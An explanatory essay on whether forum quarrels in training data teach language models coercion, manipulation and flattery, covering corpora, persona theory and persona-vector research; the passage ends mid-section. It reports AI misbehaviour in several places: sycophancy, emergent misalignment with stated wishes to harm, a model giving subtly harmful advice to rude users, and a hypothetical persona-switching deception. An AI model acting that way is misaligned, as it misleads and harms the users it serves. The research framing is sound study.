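# How the conversations a language model is trained on shape the way it treats people

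## Background on training stages and social strategies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of human text. This text includes books, news and code, as well as forum threads and comment sections where people talk, ask for advice and argue. Many users now talk to chatbots about their problems with other people. The conversations a model learned from may affect how it treats these users and how it advises them to treat others, but to what extent is an open question.

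A user might write that her boyfriend has gone through her phone for the second time, that they shouted at each other and he slept on the sofa, and that she wants to know what to do. A model could conciliate by proposing that the two of them wait a day and then agree on a rule about phones. It could flatter her by saying how maturely she has treated someone who doesn't deserve it. It could urge her to leave him. Or it could suggest that she threaten to tell his parents about his gambling debts unless he hands over his own passwords.

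OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not give a verdict but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Reporting the change, PC Gamer remarked that anyone who wants to hear "dump him" can still get that answer on the discussion site Reddit. If models learn how people answer such questions partly from sites like Reddit, they plausibly pick up the manners along with the language.

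A model's default social strategy is how it treats people when it has not been instructed how to treat them. Its repertoire is wider and includes every social tactic it can recognise or produce when asked. For example, a model that can write a blackmail note for a crime novel may never threaten anyone itself.

### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In it a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. (Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one.) The model takes in the words so far and spreads its probability over all the words that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really came next gets a larger share. For a text of words w₁ to w_T, training pushes down the quantity

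L = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which adds up the model's surprise at each word. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total. A word at one in a hundred adds 4.6.

The sum of prediction errors does not measure kindness or honesty. Each word of a blackmailer's message counts as much as each word of an apology, and the model lowers the sum by predicting either well. Predicting a quarrel also takes some grasp of who is speaking and what people in their emotional state tend to write next, so the objective rewards learning how people threaten each other as much as how they reconcile.

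Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If the phone story is written as a forum post, the model will probably continue it with comments in that forum's style. If the same story appears in a family therapist's case notes, the advice will change. A base model therefore has no single way of dealing with people, and anyone who wants to test its default behavior has to choose a document for it to continue.

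Developers now add a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, called midtraining, which uses a smaller and more selected mix of text. Usage of the term varies (*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as a phase longer than fine-tuning but shorter than pretraining, whose data often include code, mathematics and material in the form of instructions, mixed with general text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, about one-sixtieth as many. The models then train on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, to handle longer texts. If the midtraining mix contains instructions with polite answers, the base model has already been trained on examples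 of an assistant's manners, so an argument about what forums teach a model can't treat its behaviour as the effect of raw conversation alone.

Post-training turns a model that continues documents into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. The last two are often combined, since a model of people's preferences can do the scoring. Post-training typically uses far less data than pretraining, often by orders of magnitude, but it comes last and works directly on the replies that users will see.

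Some developers write down what they are aiming for. OpenAI trains its models towards a public document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

### Threats, manipulation and flattery

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them. Love Is Respect's *Help, my partner is blackmailing me!*, a page of advice on abusive relationships, gives the example "If you break up with me, I'll post those pictures everywhere". The philosopher Maximilian Kiener explains in *Coercion* that someone making a threat proposes to leave the other person worse off if they refuse, while someone making an offer proposes to leave them better off if they agree. Identifying either one therefore requires a baseline, an account of how things would have gone otherwise.

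Whether a proposal counts as an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline it is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion retells a case from Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Less extreme versions are common in quarrels between couples. A boyfriend who always reads his girlfriend's messages might promise to stop if she gives up a friend, and only the moral baseline shows what is wrong with the bargain.

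In blackmail, the threatened act may be legitimate on its own. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but Kiener argues that tying the report to an unrelated demand makes the pressure improper.

Manipulation means getting someone to act by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, in a way that bypasses their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics commonly called manipulative, including guilt trips, gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours) and emotional blackmail, such as threatening to sulk or withdraw a friendship. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each definition leaves something out, since nagging is hardly covert and peer pressure doesn't require a false belief. The definition used here is close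 to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. Its known drawback is that it doesn't explain what deception and exploiting a weakness have in common, but that hardly matters for labelling what a chatbot writes.

Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person decides among them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make much the same distinction, and separate both from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that the other person is free to examine. Their colleague King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that supplies facts leading to a well-informed decision about someone's health with one that uses fear to press the person into a bad decision.

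Suppose the user tells her boyfriend that if he reads her messages again she will move out, and she means it. Her statement has the form of a threat, since it ties an unwelcome consequence to an act, and it may well frighten him. It isn't manipulation, though, because she has told him something true about what she will do, and he can weigh it like any other fact. An account that treats all pressure short of coercion as manipulation might include her statement, but Rudinow counted pressure as manipulation only where it aims at a weakness that leaves the target unable to resist.

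Whether the user's ultimatum is coercive depends on how coercion is defined. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only illegitimate proposals coerce. A boss who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not coercing an employee, but a boss who threatens to fire her unless she has sex with him is. The user has a right to move out, so on these views her ultimatum is not coercive. Other philosophers leave morality out of the definition. They hold that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is also coercing someone, and some of them could say the same of the user. The moralised definition is more useful for studying chatbots, because if we counted "I'm moving out" as coercion along with "I'll post those pictures", we would count nearly every frank talk about a failing relationship as coercive.

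The philosopher Hallie Liberto argues that the moral problem with a relationship ultimatum depends on whether it is a warning or a true threat, whether the speaker is certain that the partner will give in, and whether the speaker is sincere. If the user does not intend to leave, she is bluffing, which is a form of deception. So a researcher cannot always tell from the wording alone which tactic she is using.

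Social sycophancy means protecting a user's self-image too much, by validating them, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their framing. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea, building on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. A sycophantic reply may overprotect a user's positive face, which is their desire for affirmation, or their negative face, which is their desire not to be imposed on. In one of the paper's examples, someone who has had bad falls on a longboard and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A sycophantic reply offers strategies for fearlessness, while a better one questions the premise and points out that the fear is sensible. A later paper, *Sweet Talkers* (2026), divides social sycophancy into four types: validation, indirectness, framing and moral.

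*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open compliments as the explicit form of the same tendency and social sycophancy as the implicit form. In the phone quarrel, telling the user how mature she is would be explicit praise, while assuming that the boyfriend is the whole problem would be implicit.

Flattery can serve manipulation, since the encyclopedia's list of tactics includes charming people into wanting to please you, but a reply can be sycophantic without steering the user toward anything. Avoiding direct guidance is a fault only when the user should have received it. OpenAI wants ChatGPT not to tell a user whether to leave a boyfriend. Cheng and colleagues describe a user whose partner lies and steals her medication. A human adviser wrote "End it", while the model recommended open communication and professional help, a reply they class as sycophantic. A rater has to form a view of the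 relationship before judging such a reply.

Advising an action is also different from taking it. The model that suggests using the gambling debts is recommending that the user coerce someone else, not coercing her. A model goes further if it threatens someone itself to get something done. Evidence about one behaviour does not necessarily apply to the other.

### The seeding claim

Anthropic, which makes Claude, expects its models to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in their training, as it writes in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). The seeding claim is a darker and more specific version of that expectation. It holds that conflict-rich conversational text in pretraining makes coercive or manipulative tactics part of a model's default behaviour. The claim needs five things to be true:

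1. The text contains the tactics.
2. The model learns them.
3. They become default behaviour, and not only knowledge.
4. They survive post-training.
5. The effect comes from this text and not from another source.

If any one of them fails, so does the claim, and it may hold for one tactic and fail for another.

Researchers can find out whether the training text contains the tactics by counting examples of them. A raw dump of a forum is a poor substitute for the training mix, because developers filter and reweight what they collect. The Olmo 3 team released both its pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text and the mix it used, so researchers can count directly in the mix. Researchers would ideally also record how each thread treats the tactic. If a man boasts of blackmailing his former girlfriend and two hundred replies tell him that he has committed a crime, the thread contains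 blackmail but also a strong lesson against it.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned these tactics by asking it to identify a guilt trip in a message or to write one. With a base model, they can compare the probabilities it assigns to a threatening continuation and a peaceful one. A high score on these tests shows only that the model is able to use the tactics, not how likely it is to use them in conversation.

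Testing whether a model uses a social tactic by default requires prompts that don't ask for the tactic. A model learns to write as many kinds of speaker, or personas, but may adopt only a few of them without instructions. Akbulut and colleagues compare a model told to use manipulative cues with the same model given a hidden goal, no such instructions, and an order not to deceive. The second condition is closer to default behaviour, though the hidden goal still supplies a motive. The researchers also separate propensity, how often the model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, how far people change their beliefs or behaviour. Only propensity bears on this premise, because a model that makes an ineffective threat has still used the tactic.

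The obvious way to test whether a social strategy survives post-training is to compare the same model's responses to the same prompts before and after. If the model makes fewer threats afterward, post-training may have removed the habit, or it may have changed the model's behavior only in situations like those in its training examples. The tests should therefore include long conversations and unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's admission about its own models shows that post-training can fall short of its target, but not where the remaining faults come from.

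The last premise is causal, and the clearest evidence for it would come from comparing two models trained identically except that one never saw the suspect text. A less direct method is data attribution, which estimates which documents are responsible for a given behaviour. With either method, researchers have to account for other explanations, such as fiction in the training data, the prompt and the rewards used in post-training.

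A case from 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to the company's account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The new reward was part of post-training and did not come from forums. But the main signal could only have held sycophancy in check if the model already tended toward it, and the account leaves open whether that tendency came from pretraining or from earlier rounds of reward. Forum quarrels are not an obvious source of it. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the human advisers are mostly blunt, so a model that simply copied them would be more likely to offend its users than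 to flatter them.

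## What conversational corpora contain

Some early chatbots learned to talk mainly from the discussion site Reddit. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes models that Facebook pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from the site. Each example paired a comment with the whole thread leading up to it, and the model had to predict the comment. Training used the usual pretraining objective, but counted only errors on the comment. If the thread ended with an accusation, the model had to predict whatever somebody wrote back, whether an apology or an insult. The team then fine-tuned the models on a smaller set of conversations chosen to show personality, knowledge and empathy. This tuning could also reduce bad traits learned from the large corpora, such as toxicity.

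Forum text makes up a much smaller share of the training data for general-purpose models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that conversations make up 5% of the training mix, or 168 billion of about 3,500 billion tokens. That category includes Reddit, the programming site Stack Overflow, chat logs and YouTube subtitles, so personal disputes must make up a good deal less than 5%. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents an open corpus in which Reddit supplies 89 billion of 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%, nearly fifteen times as many as the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg.

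Both percentages may understate the amount of conversation, because the web pages that fill most of each corpus can contain discussions too. The Falcon team searched its web data for pages where users take turns. This data improved the models' test scores, but there was very little of it. The percentages are also two or three years old and come from unusually open projects. Soldaini and colleagues complain that the companies behind proprietary models disclose little or nothing about their data.

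Developers now obtain Reddit text differently. All three projects relied on Pushshift, an archive of the site. Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, which shut Pushshift down, and the service later returned only for moderators, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025). Reddit now licenses its data to AI companies, but the business looks unsettled. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported in July that Reddit was debating whether to renew a $60 million deal with Google, whose AI search answers were reducing visits to Reddit. Reddit's shares then fell 21% after an earnings report that announced no new licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

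Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*), out of $895 million in total revenue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*). The remaining $48 million or so includes licensing. These figures don't show how much Reddit text a buyer trains on. A buyer might also use the text to look up answers to users' questions, which isn't training.

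### How a thread becomes training text

A forum thread is a tree, in which one post draws many replies and each reply can draw more. A language model reads text as a single sequence, so developers have to flatten the tree, and their method affects how much of a dispute the model sees. Suppose the woman whose boyfriend went through her phone posts her story. One commenter tells her to leave him. The boyfriend finds the thread and answers that commenter. Further down, somebody else suggests that the couple talk.

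The Falcon team kept the branches of such a thread intact by restricting attention, the part of a model that lets each word draw on earlier ones. The team laid out the comments one branch at a time and prevented each comment from drawing on text outside its own branch. When the model predicts the boyfriend's answer, it can use the original post and the advice to leave, but not the suggestion to talk. Earlier projects had sampled single paths through a thread, which meant either repeating the opening posts or leaving out some replies. In quick tests, the Falcon team found no benefit from the new method on standard tasks.

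The model can learn from the crowd's disagreement even though it never sees the replies side by side. If forty people tell the woman to leave and ten tell her to wait, the model has to predict fifty replies to the same post. Its error is smallest when it gives "leave" about four times the probability of "wait".

Soldaini and colleagues compared three other formats by training a small model, of 1.2 billion parameters, on each:

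- **Single items.** Every post and every comment is a separate document. The model reads the woman's story in one place and the boyfriend's defence in another, with nothing to connect them.
- **Partial threads.** The comments run together as a dialogue, but the post stands apart. The model sees people arguing about a story that it can't see.
- **Full threads.** The post and all its comments form one document, so the model sees her account together with what the crowd made of it.

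Single items gave the best results, and Dolma uses them. The team suspected that the artificial formatting needed to join the pieces had hurt the other two formats. But its tests covered skills such as question answering and common-sense reasoning, not how a model treats people. Using single items also removes the record of who was answering whom. A model can still learn about disputes from them, since commenters often restate what they're reacting to ("if he's threatening you, save the messages"). But a threat and the reply to it will seldom appear in the same document, at least in this part of the corpus.

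The Dolma team also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, or very roughly 90 words, which excludes a bare "dump him". It removed comments with fewer than three net votes, partly because low-scoring material is more likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. It excluded 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums and whatever moderators had removed elsewhere, then ran a toxicity filter over the rest. Anyone who judges the corpus by browsing the site will therefore expect too many one-line insults. They may also underrate how much voters influence the corpus, because a comment needs at least three net votes to be included.

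### Advice and judgement forums

Reddit consists of user-run forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". In 2022, according to Reagle, Reddit named r/AmItheAsshole its most-viewed community. The photographer Marc Beaulac started it in 2013 to ask strangers whether he was in the wrong in a dispute about office air conditioning. He had to wear a suit, and when a colleague in beach clothes complained of the cold, he told her to put on a sweater.

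People who post there describe a non-violent conflict, and others judge it. After 18 hours a bot tallies the comments and labels the post. The possible labels are that the poster is "the asshole", that the poster is not, that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, or that the judges need more information. Commenters therefore don't have to find a villain, although the rules tell them that their main task is to "assign blame and pass judgment". The commenter with the most votes in a thread earns a point towards a public rank, which gives people a reason to write what the crowd will like, whether or not it is the fairest reading of the story.

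The judges usually hear only one party. Posters are supposed to present both sides, but they choose what to include. In Reagle's *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, a woman explains that her husband recognised their story when a YouTuber read it aloud. He found unkind comments about himself and asked to post his own version. Most people who appear in these stories presumably never get to tell their side. Some of the stories aren't true, and Reagle counts hoaxes as part of the genre's history.

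One-sided narration could teach a model something like social sycophancy. Commenters who side with the poster usually accept the poster's framing, and a model trained to predict many such comments may learn to accept it too. But commenters who point out flaws in the story provide examples of the opposite. Which kind of comment is more common in the training data depends on how often commenters side against the poster and which comments survive filtering. Researchers also use the forum's posts to test models because each post comes with a human verdict, but those verdicts carry the same biases.

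Reddit's users aren't a representative sample of humanity. Reagle cites estimates that about 64% of them are men and that 97% of the site's posts and comments are in English. The forums also differ in how people are expected to treat each other. On r/offmychest, where people share things they can't tell anyone they know, the rules require every comment to support the poster. Former moderators of r/relationship_advice took over r/relationships because they wanted "a kinder, gentler version" of the forum they had left, where some of the other moderators had been trolling users. A corpus drawn only from r/offmychest would contain far more validation than one drawn only from r/AmItheAsshole, though both would appear as Reddit in a table of sources.

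Much of what people bring to these forums is ordinary unhappiness. Dolan (2022) describes a study in which Charlotte Entwistle of Lancaster University and her colleagues analysed 184,631 posts from r/relationships. They identified 25 common problems, and trouble with communication ranked second and third. They also found that more men than women sought support for heartache.

The most widely shared figures on the replies come from an informal analysis, published as a chart that went viral in autumn 2025. It showed advice on r/relationship_advice shifting towards ending the relationship. The online magazine Pirate Wires interviewed the chart's author, George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo. Shao had used AI to pick out the most upvoted comments on posts since 2010 and sort them by the advice they gave. Levkoff's *Should you trust Reddit relationship advice?*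 gives the sample as 1.1 million comments.

About half of the top comments now say to end the relationship. Advice to set boundaries or see a therapist has also become more common, while advice to communicate or compromise has declined. Samuel James, a columnist at Mere Orthodoxy, estimated from the chart that "leave" was about 10% more common than "communicate" in 2010 and is now roughly three times as common.

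None of these accounts gives an error rate for the AI's sorting, which matters because the categories overlap. "Tell him it stops or you're gone" could count as setting a boundary, communicating or ending things. The posts may also have changed. Pirate Wires describes inflammatory stories with obvious villains, such as a boyfriend who steals the money for the vet's bill, and commenters suspect that some of these stories are AI-generated. If such posts have become more common, advice to leave would also become more common even if the commenters' judgement had stayed the same. Levkoff suspects that bots wrote some of the replies. The chart is decent evidence that top-voted comments often tell people to leave, but weaker evidence that commenters have become less patient with the same problems.

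James infers that a chatbot trained on Reddit will learn to treat "leave" as the advice users want. But in the stolen-medication example from Cheng and colleagues, the human adviser said to leave and the model did not. One example doesn't show how models usually behave, but it is evidence against the idea that they simply repeat the forum's advice. Even if James is right, telling someone to leave is neither coercion nor manipulation. A model that picked up the habit would give hasty advice, which is a different fault from the one in the seeding claim.

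### Practising, reporting, condemning and recommending

Pirate Wires describes a post by a woman who asked her husband for more help around the house. He answered that they should just get a divorce, and later admitted that he had said it to scare her into dropping the subject. That was a threat and a bluff. It reached Reddit only because she reported it, and the top comment condemned it as manipulation. (The magazine thinks a machine almost certainly wrote that comment, in which case future models may learn disapproval of manipulation partly from earlier models.)

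A text practises a tactic if its author uses it on the person they're addressing. It reports a tactic if it describes somebody using one, condemns it if it calls it wrong, and recommends it if it urges someone to use it. A single post can do all four, as in this invented one:

| Line of the post | What it does |
|---|---|
| "When I packed a bag, he said he'd send my photos to my boss." | Reports coercion |
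| "That's blackmail, and it was a vile thing to do." | Condemns it |
| "My sister says I should threaten to tell his parents about his gambling." | Reports a recommendation |
| "If this ever happens to you, find out what he's hiding and use it." | Recommends coercion |
| "Please don't ask for his side. Anyone with a heart would just believe me." | Practises manipulation |

The plea to "anyone with a heart" is the politest line in the post and the only one meant to pressure readers. It makes a fair question feel cruel so that they will stop asking it. The sister's advice is harder to label because the poster passes it on without endorsing it, and only the next line shows that she agrees.

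In advice threads, the tactic was usually used elsewhere, at home or by text message, before anyone posted. In *The advice genre*, Reagle divides advice into disclosure, judgement, framing, authority and suggestion. Reports belong mostly to disclosure, condemnations to judgement and recommendations to suggestion. Using a tactic within the thread has no obvious place in the list, although posters and commenters can certainly manipulate each other. So the first premise of the seeding claim, that the text contains the tactics, is easy to accept for reports and condemnations. It is much less clear how often people coerce each other in the threads themselves.

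A report of a threat can teach a model that predicts words some of the same things as the threat itself. If the woman quotes her boyfriend's message in full, the model has to predict his threat word by word, just as it would if it had the original message. But her post also shows that she fears him, and she calls the threat blackmail in the next line, so the model can learn both how such a man writes and what people think of him.

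Counting hostile words misses all of this. In the invented post, the obvious ones are "blackmail" and "vile", and both belong to the condemnation. A bigger sample wouldn't solve the problem. Imagine two collections of 1,000 threads that open with the same 1,000 threats. In collection A, 900 of the replies condemn the threat and 100 applaud it. In collection B, 100 condemn it and 900 applaud. If a condemnation contains two hostile words on average and applause contains none, the replies in A hold 1,800 hostile words and those in B hold 200. By that count A looks nine times as bad. A model trained on whole threads would learn roughly

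p(applause | threat) = 0.1 from A, and 0.9 from B.

B is the collection that presents threats as welcome. The count indicates the opposite because it ignores the text before each word, which next-word prediction depends on.

If a developer splits both collections into single comments, as Dolma does, the number of hostile words stays the same, but the threats and their replies are no longer in the same document. The model then has little chance to learn either probability, except from commenters who describe the threat they're answering.

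## Knowing a tactic and using it by default

The seeding claim requires coercive or manipulative tactics to be part of a model's default behaviour, and not just of its repertoire.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *LLM Persona Unlearning*. They score each reply from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses a persona, such as an evil or a sycophantic one, and average the scores over the replies a model might give to a question under a particular set of instructions. The average can be close to zero under a chatbot's ordinary instructions, which is its default behavior, and high under instructions that request the persona. To also remove the model's ability to adopt the persona, a developer would have to keep the average low under every instruction that requests it.

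Removing a model's ability to be rude is hard. The team tried to do this with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that could be rude on request. After one standard method, the model correctly predicted 80% of the tokens in its old rude answers, down from 98%. But on a scale where 100 means that the rudeness has gone, its score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, because it could still be rude using different words. Another method raised the score to 73.7, but the model's answers then scored 1.1 out of 100 for quality, so it had mostly lost the ability to write. The team's own method, which edits the model's internal representation of the persona, did better but somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

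### A mixture of speakers

One explanation of how a model can know a tactic and seldom use it starts from the many people who wrote its training text. The model learns how different sorts of speaker write. Given a prompt, it infers which sort is probably talking and continues accordingly. As a formula:

p(reply | prompt) = Σ p(persona | prompt) × p(reply | persona, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the personas. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, use an integral instead of a sum, but the idea is the same. The term p(persona | prompt) is the weight that a persona gets in this situation, and p(reply | persona, prompt) is how likely that persona is to give this reply. A persona can stay in the repertoire, with all its tactics intact, while its weight in ordinary conversation is close to zero.

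The weights follow Bayes' rule:

p(persona | prompt) = p(prompt | persona) × p(persona) / p(prompt).

Suppose a model has to continue a message that begins "You humiliated me in front of my friends, and now you're going to listen." Suppose 5% of the speakers in its training text are manipulators, and a manipulator is eight times as likely as anyone else to open a message this heatedly. Before the model reads the opening, the odds that the writer is a manipulator are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The opening multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%.

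If manipulators go on to make a threat 40% of the time and other people 1% of the time, the chance of a threat rises from about 3% to about 13%, though the model itself is the same in both cases. A second line that was equally strong evidence would raise the manipulator's weight to 77%, but in practice an angry line is weaker evidence when it follows another angry line.

The same arithmetic suggests that filtering the training text to halve the share of manipulators, to 2.5%, would lower their weight after the heated opening from 30% to 17%. But if a filter removed nine-tenths of the heated openings that ordinary people write and missed all the manipulators', heat would become a much stronger sign of manipulation, and the weight would rise to about 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model's behavior in a conflict depends on who is angry in the corpus and what they do next,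 as well as on how much conflict the corpus contains.

In a chat, the heated words usually come from the user, and the model writes the reply. Its reply then depends on how much weight it gives each sort of person who might answer such a message. In the training text, that person could be a furious boyfriend, a patient friend or a moderator who locks the thread.

Choi and Li showed how easily a prompt can shift the weight a model gives to different personas. They gave a Llama 2 chatbot statements that fit or contradicted one of 99 personas and asked whether it would say them. Its answers matched the persona 65.5% of the time. When they added three well-chosen examples before the question, the rate rose to 88.1%. Agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of how a model will act, but the increase took very little text.

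### From simulators to the persona selection model

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to a law of physics. The same model can write a schemer or a peacemaker, depending on the text it starts from, just as the same physical law governs a rock and two people with opposite goals. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. It argues that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and can make them pursue those goals with as little skill as the story requires.

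The blog Astral Codex Ten retells one of janus's anecdotes. A user got a dumb answer from a model, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart answer. The model already had the ability, but the first prompt hadn't called for a clever speaker.

Chatbots complicate this picture because they behave like one character rather than many. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim the general idea is original. They argue that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with the Assistant.

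On this account, post-training works like evidence about who the Assistant is. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the example above, suppose that a manipulator is half as likely as other people to answer an insult patiently. Ten independent examples of patient answers would cut the chance that the Assistant is a manipulator from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 19,500. A heated prompt would still multiply the odds by eight, but that would raise the chance to only about 1 in 2,400. The model would still know how manipulators write, so a novelist could still ask it for a convincing one.

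The arithmetic also shows a weakness of this kind of training. A charming manipulator would answer an insult as patiently as a decent adviser, so training on a patient answer doesn't make the model more like one than the other. To rule out the manipulator, developers need examples in which the two would act differently, such as one where the truth will disappoint the user.

The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from surprising side effects of training. When researchers train a chatbot to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it, the chatbot also starts expressing a wish to harm people. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broad bad behaviour. If the users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests a malicious author, and the broad change doesn't appear.

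Researchers have also found patterns of internal activity that appear when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people. Strengthening these patterns artificially makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive too. Other work that Marks and colleagues cite found that emotional conversations can push a chatbot away from its usual Assistant-like state, which is roughly what we would expect from the example of the heated message. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) found that a base model's probabilities revealed hidden intentions that the chatbot built on it missed when asked. This suggests that models have more information about speakers than their answers show.

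### Objections to the persona account

A persona may be only a useful description of behaviour that has some other cause. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead the user even though neither character lies, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

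They call a mechanism that switches between personas a router. A router trained to keep users talking could pick whichever persona each user finds most engaging, perhaps a flatterer for one and a provocateur for another. The model would still have learned the personas in pretraining, but it would have picked up the habit of using them on people from the reward.

At one extreme is the view that the model is an alien agent with its own goals that only playacts the Assistant. At the other is the view that the model has no goals and runs its characters as an operating system runs programs. The evidence so far doesn't show which view is right. Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current chatbots behave, but less confident that they explain everything, or that the account will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

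*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that fit the account less well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The stories never mentioned an AI, so they gave the model no direct evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

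In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The team also swapped the two topics, in case one was easier to learn. The chatbot adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When the team instructed the chatbot to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. It had learned both quirks, and its current persona determined which one it used. Pretraining probably hadn't supplied a persona that talks about bees when told not to do something, and the researchers prefer to describe the effect as a match between similar internal states.

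For the seeding claim, this suggests a danger from calm, knowledgeable commenters who recommend finding out what your boyfriend is hiding. They have much more in common with a chatbot than people who scream at strangers in a comment section do, and might therefore influence it more. This is an extrapolation, because the team trained finished chatbots on stories. When it mixed the stories into text resembling pretraining data for a base model, the characters had a much weaker effect.

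Post-training may also create behaviour that no persona in the training text had. Reinforcement learning alone can produce goal-directed behaviour, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go to a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. The evidence for language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. One comparison of models before and after post-training found that under 1% of the internal features it examined were new, but some features of this kind govern important behaviour such as refusing requests.

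In an experiment of their own, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a task it likes or one it dislikes, such as planning a mass poisoning, and they stopped the message just before the result. When the model completed one such message, the coin landed on the side for the liked task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the message, its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. So post-training had changed how the model predicts a user's words as well as how it writes the Assistant's. That counts against the strictest version of the view, in which a chatbot is still a pure predictor that has only settled on a character.

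If rewards can create new habits, a chatbot could become coercive because training rewarded coercion, even if forum conversations contributed nothing. Values that developers try to instil early may also need later training before they affect behaviour much. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), most of the difference between training recipes appeared only after post-training.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

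The persona account implies that a base model already has the personas that post-training draws on. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies of the model saved throughout its training. The team looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits. They studied four traits, which were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

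A base model doesn't take instructions well, so the team gave it a character to write about. One description says that Alex wants to cause harm, and another that he is guided by a strong ethical compass. After each description comes the start of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and the model continues the text. Another model rates each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team discards those that fail on either. It then averages the activations at one layer of the model over the remaining evil continuations, does the same for the kind ones, and subtracts:

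v = h̄(evil) − h̄(kind).

To apply the vector, the researchers add it to the model's activations while the model writes about new situations with no description of Alex's character:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical length of an activation vector in that model, and c sets the strength of the push. For evil, c was 0.5, so the team added a vector half as long as a typical activation.

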